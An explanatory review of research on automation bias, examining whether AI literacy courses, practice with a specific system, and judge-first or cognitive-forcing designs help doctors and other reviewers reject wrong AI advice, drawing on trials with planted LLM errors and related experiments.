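Doctors who have taken a course on AI still follow some wrong advice from it. It is much less clear whether the course makes them follow less of it, because the main trials trained all their participants. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training could not prevent automation bias. Later research hasn't settled the question, but it gives some reason to doubt that general lessons about AI are enough.

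AI literacy training teaches reviewers what AI systems do, where they fail and how to check their output. It differs from practice with one system, which can teach reviewers that system's typical errors.

### A 20-hour course in Pakistan

Ihsan Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues ran two trials with doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to the preprint of one trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the course taught them what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS says the doctors also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

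Parts of such a course could work against each other. Lessons on prompts and capabilities should help a doctor get better answers from a model, but they may also encourage her to rely on it more. Lessons on evaluating output should help her catch its mistakes. If only the first lessons work, she will accept more of the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. A fair test of training therefore has to measure how often doctors accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

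Testing what people know about AI isn't enough to show whether they will reject its wrong advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models are trained scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). They rated their understanding of AI's concepts, advantages and disadvantages more highly, but their scores for recognising persuasion by AI were not significantly higher.

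### Planted errors

In the first of Qazi's trials discussed here, 44 trained physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could all consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual resources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The other half had recommendations with no deliberate errors.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The recommendation suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not part of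 the case.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. Both groups' average scores include the three cases without planted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole unadjusted gap came from the other three cases, where the physicians shown planted errors would have scored about 62%, compared with 85% for the others.

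The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group did. Planted errors could mislead only those who looked at the recommendations, so the gap among them was probably larger, at about 33 points on the affected cases (23 divided by 0.7).

This trial is more realistic than experiments that show everyone the advice, because doctors could choose whether to consult the model. But the researchers set the model's error rate, so the trial can't show how often trained doctors would make such mistakes with an unaltered model.

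### Comparison groups the trial lacked

The trial shows that training didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it can't show how much the training helped, because every physician took the course. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, says the researchers found that AI literacy training made no difference to automation bias. The trial's design can't support that claim, as Bihorac recognises. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the planted errors, in which case the course prevented nearly half of that loss. They might also have lost 14 points, which would mean the course had no effect, or fewer if the course made physicians too trusting.

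To find out, researchers could give the course to a random half of physicians and then randomise the planted errors within each half:

benefit of training = points lost by untrained physicians − points lost by trained physicians

Measuring the benefit of training would take many more people. The preprint's confidence interval for the 14-point loss runs from about 8 to 20 points. If a trial added another 44 physicians who had no training, its estimate of the benefit would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. It could easily miss a 7-point benefit, such as a reduction in the loss from 21 points to 14. The trial would also need to check whether trained physicians rejected more of the correct recommendations.

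Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap in scores may come from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. A physician who rejects a wrong recommendation but can't make the diagnosis herself will score lower than one who had the right recommendation, even though she hasn't relied on the model too much. Yet the trial's registered plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats a larger difference in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias.

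Losing the model's help could explain much of the gap. In Qazi's other trial, trained physicians without a language model scored 42.6% on a similar exercise, below the 62% estimated for cases with planted errors. The comparison is rough because the cases may have differed in difficulty, but the physicians might have done no better on the cases with planted errors if they had received no recommendations.

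### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. If a senior neurologist had suggested ALS, the physicians might have made just as many mistakes. A study could test this by giving a control group the same wrong recommendations under a specialist's name. If that group made fewer mistakes, the physicians were trusting the AI's advice more because it came from an AI.

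The available evidence mostly supports the objection. In the chest X-ray experiment published in 2021, wrong advice misled doctors whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a radiologist. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a similar result from a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The faculty rated the advice equally highly and adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought it came from an AI or a human.

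AI could still be more misleading than a colleague because of how it writes. Sánchez thinks it plausible that a language model's fluent, assured writing conveys more confidence than its output deserves, though the studies he reviewed did not test this directly. An experiment that changes only the label can't test it, because both groups read the same writing. Researchers would have to compare the model's wrong advice with wrong advice that specialists wrote.

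Wrong AI advice is just as dangerous for patients if the objection is right, but the objection affects what a course should teach. If doctors are vulnerable to wrong advice from anyone, learning how a language model works may help them less than learning to check advice against the patient's record. A physician could have caught the ALS error by looking for the muscle test.

Doctors may find this kind of checking hard. Ashoo describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the made-up statements (hallucinations) in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and detection was no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might do better.

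### Trained physicians with and without a model

Qazi's companion trial tested whether physicians trained to use language models benefit from having one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 physicians took part and 58 finished. Half were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o alongside conventional resources, and the rest had conventional resources only. Participants had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

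Physicians who used the model scored 71.4%, and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, and both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but LUMS reports that physicians beat the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed.

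In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only 2 points. The Pakistani course can't confidently be credited with the larger gain, because the companion trial had no untrained group either. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists two planned groups of physicians, both required to have at least 10 hours of training.

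The Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, since those without a model scored 43%, compared with 74% for Goh's. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the Pakistani physicians also closed a larger share of the gap between unaided physicians and the model alone. In Goh's study, that gap was 16 points, and physicians with access to GPT-4 closed about an eighth of it. In Pakistan, the gap was about 39 points, and physicians with access closed about 70% of it.

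Training could explain why the Pakistani physicians gained a larger share, perhaps because they wrote better prompts. But they also used a newer model, and people who do poorly on their own may be more willing to follow advice. The two trials used different groups of doctors in different countries, so comparing the trials cannot isolate the effect of the course.

Even if the course did produce the larger gain, it may have worked by making physicians defer more to the model. That would help them when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which fits the results of both Pakistani trials. The same team later tested a behavioural nudge as a different safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

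### Lessons for lay people and students

In a 2022 experiment, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin randomised the training given to lay people who made decisions with help from a machine-learning model. Some received no tutorial. Others received an interactive or non-interactive tutorial, covering either machine learning in general or the specific model they would use.

An interactive tutorial about the specific model helped people who were good at the task rely less on the model when they could outperform it. It didn't change how much weaker performers relied on the model. To use a warning that a model fails on certain cases, a person must be able to solve those cases. A junior doctor who can't diagnose myasthenia gravis may learn to doubt the software without being able to improve on its answer.

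This is better evidence about training than the Pakistani trials provide, because the training was randomly assigned. But lay people who spend a few minutes on a tutorial may respond differently from doctors who take a 20-hour course, and the models the lay people used were simpler than today's chatbots.

An exercise with medical students is weaker evidence. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same.

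The chatbot therefore helped more students than it harmed, but it still misled some of them despite the lecture. The exercise can't show whether it would have misled more students without the lecture. Students with the lowest initial scores gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve.

Hayden and colleagues also found that students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They suggest that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings only weakly support this, because a student who changes her answer after using a chatbot can correctly say that it influenced her without knowing whether the new answer is right. She presumably wouldn't have given the new answer if she had known it was wrong.

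### Does a little knowledge make people more deferential?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries to see how background in AI relates to deference to its advice. People had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

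The table shows the predicted chance that people would change their answer after receiving AI advice.

| Measure of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity: had heard or read about AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge: answers to two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience: programming and using AI applications | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

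Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They argue that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot recognise its limits. If they are right, an hour's introduction to AI could make a caseworker defer to it more, and only much longer training would make her defer less.

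But the survey measured people's background rather than changing it. Someone who programs computers probably differs in many ways from someone who has never heard of AI, so teaching the second person to program might not make them respond like the first. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of roughly 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly.

The 25% and 16% also include switches to correct advice, so the most knowledgeable people could have rejected good recommendations too. Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who did worst in the practice rounds and whose first answer was wrong, accuracy after AI advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that some people with more background used the advice better, though they may simply have been more capable.

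### West Point cadets

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who receive lessons in AI as well as military training. It compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for several differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

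Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow right advice. However, these percentages seem to be based on all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where people agreed with it from the start. About half of the advice was right, so both groups kept their answer in roughly nine out of ten trials with right advice. Many people must already have had the right answer, so keeping it was not underreliance.

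The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both conditions. Paying attention to testing is useful in real work, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain their better results, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The academy didn't choose its cadets at random. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The researchers tested them in 2025, three years after the public survey and after chatbots had become widely familiar.

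The researchers' analysis also makes AI lessons a less likely explanation for the cadets' advantage. The gap between cadets and the public remained after they adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, and background in AI did not significantly predict whether someone would follow wrong advice. The advantage may have come from something else, such as military training in careful decisions or the expectation that they would one day identify real aircraft. West Point could test its AI lessons by giving them to a random half of new cadets before the aircraft task and to the rest afterwards.

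## Do practice and feedback with one system teach reviewers when to overrule it?

Reviewers can learn to check a system more carefully by practicing with it, but mainly if they see it fail during training. Teaching them where it tends to fail has improved decisions in some experiments and not in others. Everyday use is a poor way to learn when to overrule a system, because reviewers who follow its advice may never see what would have happened if they hadn't.

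A reviewer gains more from knowing which cases a particular system gets wrong than from learning in a general AI course that systems make mistakes. In the earlier worked example, the reviewer and the algorithm disagreed in 26 of 100 cases, and she would have got 90 right by always following it. Suppose that eight of the disagreements involve patients with a metal implant, which causes the software to make errors, and that she is right in six of those eight. If she keeps her own answer for these patients and follows the algorithm for everyone else, she gets 94 right.

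### Seeing the system fail in training

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice with a system that always works could even make complacency worse, since each correct answer gives people a reason to check less. Manzey's group in Berlin also tested practice that included failures.

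Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a response. Students could open gauges and graphs to check the aid. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

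In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid later missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure as the second had from training, but in a hospital that first failure would involve a patient.

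The training did not help when the aid failed in a different way, by giving a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same research group that found the reverse pattern. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

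The students had some reason to limit their distrust in this way, because a faulty alarm is weak evidence of the quality of a diagnosis. But such limited distrust means that training has to include every kind of error that matters. A radiologist who practises on scans where software marks harmless vessels may learn to question its marks without learning to search the scans it leaves unmarked.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran a larger experiment with 88 students and the same simulation. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave 5 or 20 right ones before it made another mistake. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. The researchers had explicitly told everyone to check the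 diagnoses, so seeing a failure had an effect beyond that of the warning.

Among the students who worked longest, an early failure sharply reduced trust in the aid, and trust recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust recovered. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure, and the extra checks did not significantly slow them down. That is encouraging, although the session lasted only two hours.

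Checking the readings did not always prevent errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at everything they needed. The other five had opened all the necessary readings, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Requiring hospital doctors to open the scan before they accept a diagnosis would not prevent this kind of error.

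The size of the benefit may not carry over to other work. Across the group's experiments with this simulation, the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 12.5% (11 of 88, in this experiment) to about 75%. The readings also clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis against a patient's record often finds evidence that fits more than one disease, so an equally careful check would catch fewer mistakes.

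### Teaching people where it fails

Seeing a failure gives people a reason to check, but it doesn't necessarily tell them which cases to worry about. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, designed a short course for this purpose, which they call onboarding. They prepare and teach it in four steps:

1. People do the task both without the AI and with it. Their answers show where they are more accurate than the AI and where they already rely on it.
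2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people should change how far they rely on the AI. It looks for the groups with the largest gain, which is the number of errors people make with their present habits minus the number they would make under a new rule, such as "ignore the AI here". A group can't be very small or very large, and the same rule must suit most of its cases.
3. A language model describes each group in words. The software then finds a case outside the group that fits the description well and a case inside it that fits badly, and the model uses both to write a better description. For one group of road photos, the first description mentioned highways at night but left out that they were free of traffic. A later version included this.
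4. The learner tries a case from each group with the AI's answer on the screen, and finds out whether she and the AI were right. She then sees the description of the group, the rule, and more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The researchers tested onboarding with online workers who looked for traffic lights in blurred photos. People working alone were right 72% of the time, and the AI was right 78%. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights to 90% for those with more than five. Onboarding improved the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2%.

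It had no effect in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI. The model did much better in some subjects than in others, so there was a pattern to learn. Perhaps people did no better than the model in its weak subjects, so knowing which subjects those were would have been of little use. This would fit Chiang and Yin's finding that a tutorial about a specific model changed the behaviour only of people who were good at the task.

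An earlier experiment, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), used a simulated AI that answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others, so the researchers knew exactly what people should learn. Fifty online workers studied nine examples and wrote down a rule after each. Only 25 worked out the right rules.

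In the test, these workers had to decide whether to answer each question themselves or let the AI answer it, without seeing its answer beforehand. Those with the right rules averaged 63 out of 100, and the rest averaged 54, though those with the right rules may have been more careful readers. Even they often failed to apply their rules, and scored only 53 on the questions they handed to the AI. A worker who followed a right rule exactly would have scored 100 on the topics it covered, while one who handed every question to the AI would have scored 47.

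Overall, the taught workers scored about the same as another 50 who received no teaching. They did better on questions they answered themselves (68 against 58), but worse on those they gave to the AI (51 against 58). The comparison somewhat favors the untaught workers, because they could see the AI's answer before accepting it.

Tutorials can also teach reviewers something other than when to overrule a system. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, taught online workers the patterns that a model uses to spot fake hotel reviews. For example, people who invent a stay often name the city, while real guests describe the bathroom. After the tutorials, people judged about 60% of reviews correctly without help, which was better than people with no tutorial. Highlighting the words most important to the model raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 86% for the model alone.

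The tutorials may have made people better at the task, but they could hardly have taught anyone when to overrule the model, because the model had classified every example in them correctly. Many people also found the patterns hard to understand, and one said they couldn't find "a rhyme or reason" for the highlighted words. The people who saw highlights would have done much better by copying the model, so they mainly needed to learn that they should rarely overrule it.

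### When outcomes hide the mistake

A doctor who uses a system every day also sees whether her patients recover. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether that feedback is enough to expose a faulty AI. They recruited 223 people who said they were practising doctors, 105 for one experiment and 118 for another.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new treatment and half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the treatment was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

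At the end, the physicians rated how well the treatment worked for each group, from 0 to 100. The right ratings were 50 for both groups in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: average rating (right answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
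| Experiment 2: average rating (right answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels influenced whom the physicians treated, which may have distorted what they learned. In the second experiment, physicians treated an average of about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and 11 of the other 30, of whom about 8 recovered. They therefore saw twice as many successes in the first group, although the recovery rate was the same in both. To discover that the treatment was useless, they also had to notice that untreated patients recovered just as often.

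A physician who always followed the labels would have been in a worse position. In the first experiment, she would have treated all 30 "highly sensitive" patients and seen about 21 recover, while about 6 of the others would have recovered untreated. The labels would have looked right, and seeing more patients would have made her more certain. She could have discovered the mistake only by treating some of the patients who, according to the AI, would benefit less. Judges and lenders have a similar problem, since they never see how the people they detain or reject would have behaved.

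The physicians' failure to learn was partly reasonable. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without treatment. Among the patients they treated, the recovery rates for the two labels could easily have differed by 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who began with some confidence in the AI would have needed stronger evidence to abandon it.

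Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and hadn't been told that the AI was untested. The experiments had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the doctors' false belief that the treatment worked came from the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

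A hospital could pool its physicians' cases to learn what a single physician can't. Together, the 105 physicians in the first experiment treated about 2,800 "highly sensitive" patients and 1,750 others, and an analyst who compared the two groups' recovery rates would have seen that the labels made no difference. But this comparison would be possible only because the physicians had not always followed the AI.

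### Does medical training protect doctors?

Someone who knows the subject well may recognise wrong advice without practice with the system. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 clinicians who had completed their medical training and 10 who had not. Each read four real children's records and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software that none of them had used before underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis.

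| | Still in training | Training completed |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the suggestion was right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Right decisions when the suggestion was wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

The effect of right and wrong suggestions differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces automation bias but can also lead clinicians to dismiss good suggestions. This is plausible and resembles the finding in the mammogram experiment that very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues.

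However, the evidence about wrong suggestions comes from only ten decisions. Even if training made no difference, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 of 4 and 4 of 6 about 8% of the time. The ten decisions concerned only two children, and one child's record still included, by mistake, a sentence saying the child had autism.

Another experiment suggests that a model's advice can mislead senior doctors too. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians classified deposits in the arteries of the neck with and without a language model. Junior physicians were right without the model and wrong with it in 33 of 800 readings, and the pattern among senior physicians was similar. But the model also reduced the junior physicians' most common mistake from 88 cases to 21.

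### What long use does to skill

A reviewer needs her own skill to recognise a system's mistakes, and she may lose that skill if the system does the work for years. Manzey and colleagues found a small effect of this kind within a day. In another experiment with the spacecraft simulation, students worked with an aid for two hours and then without it. All of them diagnosed faults faster at the end than at the start, even though the aid had been providing diagnoses. They had kept checking those diagnoses, which probably gave them practice.

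The results were different for controlling the oxygen supply by hand. Students whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions got better at this, while those whose aid had also carried out the actions got slightly worse. People may therefore lose the skills they hand over completely but not those they still use for checking, though two hours in a laboratory is weak evidence of what happens over a career.

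The evidence from medicine comes from the study of Polish endoscopists mentioned earlier. Their detection rate without AI fell by about a fifth after their centres introduced it. The endoscopists may have lost skill, or the mix of patients they examined without AI may have changed. For instance, if they tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. A better test would randomly assign some endoscopists to start using AI and others to wait, then compare how well both groups do without it.

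Even if the endoscopists lost skill, the study doesn't show how well they would check the AI's output. A doctor who has become worse at searching will probably miss more of the growths that the software fails to mark, but she may still be as good as ever at recognising that a marked spot is harmless.

A general loss of skill would make a reviewer's overrides less useful, as a deadline does when it makes her less accurate. She would raise more objections, and fewer of them would be worth acting on. If she can't otherwise tell which ones are, she should defer more than before, which would give her even less practice at deciding for herself.

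## Does it help to make reviewers judge before they see the advice?

A reviewer who decides each case before she sees the advice keeps practising her own judgement. She will usually follow wrong advice less often, but she may also reject more advice that would have corrected her. In most experiments that compared this workflow with showing the advice first, judging first changed which mistakes people made more than it changed the number of mistakes.

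### Something to compare, and something to defend

But she has now committed herself to "decline", and changing it means reopening a finished case. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing improved their results.

People are also more reluctant to switch to the AI's answer when they are confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI. For each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, the odds that a person would adopt the AI's answer were 42% lower. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one confidence level would have a 37% chance at the next level up. The analysis controlled for whether each answer was right, so the pattern is not explained only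 by confident people being correct more often.

Advice that arrives late may have no effect. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people most when shown before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't revise their opinion after seeing the summary.

### Designs that force people to think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they can use the advice. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and missed it in the rest.

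In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared at once. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** people had to click a button to see the advice.
- **Update:** people answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

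The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than people without the AI. Forcing didn't significantly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that when the advice was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the experiment as showing that forcing made people rely less on correct advice.

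The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though these differences were not significant. The people who trusted and liked a system most tended to do worst when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chooses the design its doctors prefer could therefore end up with more overreliance.

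Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% among people who scored high and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low. Only the first reduction was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefited people who already enjoyed thinking. That may be right, but the two reductions differ by 7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

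Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Another form of forcing shows people only part of the AI's explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, this reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

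### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, using software that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven saw the flags from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses.

Radiologists who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them (p = 0.07). The gap came from less serious findings. When the software flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups agreed with it about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because they examined these findings carefully whatever the screen showed.

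The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5% of those that differed from the software's. They probably should have revised more. Their final diagnoses were 90% accurate and the software's were 94% accurate, and the two still disagreed on 11% of findings, so the software must have been right in about two-thirds of those disagreements. The standard for accuracy was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been reasonable readings.

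There was little sign that answering first had its intended effect of making people investigate disagreements. When radiologists saw something that the software hadn't flagged, those who had answered first wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for the others. That difference is uncertain because there were so few radiologists. The group that answered first also found the software useful for fewer images (17% against 36%). Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so the extra step didn't noticeably slow people down.

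### Advice only after a disagreement

Reviewers could save time if they saw the advice only when they wanted it or when it contradicted them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs with members of the public, who judged whether two photos showed the same person. The AI was right for 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice beside half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs, and usually followed it when they did, probably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made more mistakes that its advice would have corrected. Their overall accuracy was about the same with both designs.

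In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. The table compares this approach with showing the advice beside the photos. Its figures are shares of all pairs.

| | Advice beside the photos | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake independently and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
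| Final answer right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject correct advice more often. The on-demand experiment partly supports this, since people missed useful corrections by not asking for advice. The table doesn't support it, because both errors became less common. People who saw advice only after choosing the opposite answer did reject a larger share of the correct advice they saw, but this comparison is unfair to the design because the other group also saw plenty of advice they would have agreed with anyway.

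These people were good at telling when to switch to the AI's answer. They did so in 59% of disagreements where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, whereas people in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. Even so, the gain in overall accuracy was not significant.

The design also can't catch mistakes that the person and the AI share, which made up about a quarter of the AI's errors. If a passport officer and the system both accepted an impostor, the officer would get no message, and she would know this meant the system had reached the same result.

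### Good use of advice from the start

People can also use advice well when they see it immediately. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 online workers to identify everyday things, such as dogs and bicycles, in distorted images. A classifier's suggestions appeared beside three-quarters of the images. Different groups of workers saw suggestions from a classifier that was worse than people, about as good, or better.

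People did better with any of the three classifiers than without one, and those with the worst classifier outperformed it. Their accuracy was close to the share of images that either they or the classifier would have got right alone, so wrong advice could have done little harm.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people are experts at recognising everyday objects, participants had to rate their confidence in each answer, and they learned the right answer after every image. A radiologist also knows her task well, but she rarely finds out straight away whether she was right. Nobody answered before seeing the suggestions, so the experiment can't show which order is better.

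Direct comparisons using lay participants have given mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which people who made their own prediction before seeing the advice did slightly better, and another that found no difference.

### A language model that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders, judgement first and advice first, with 70 doctors and a custom version of GPT-4. They instructed the model to analyse each case on its own, then list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used.

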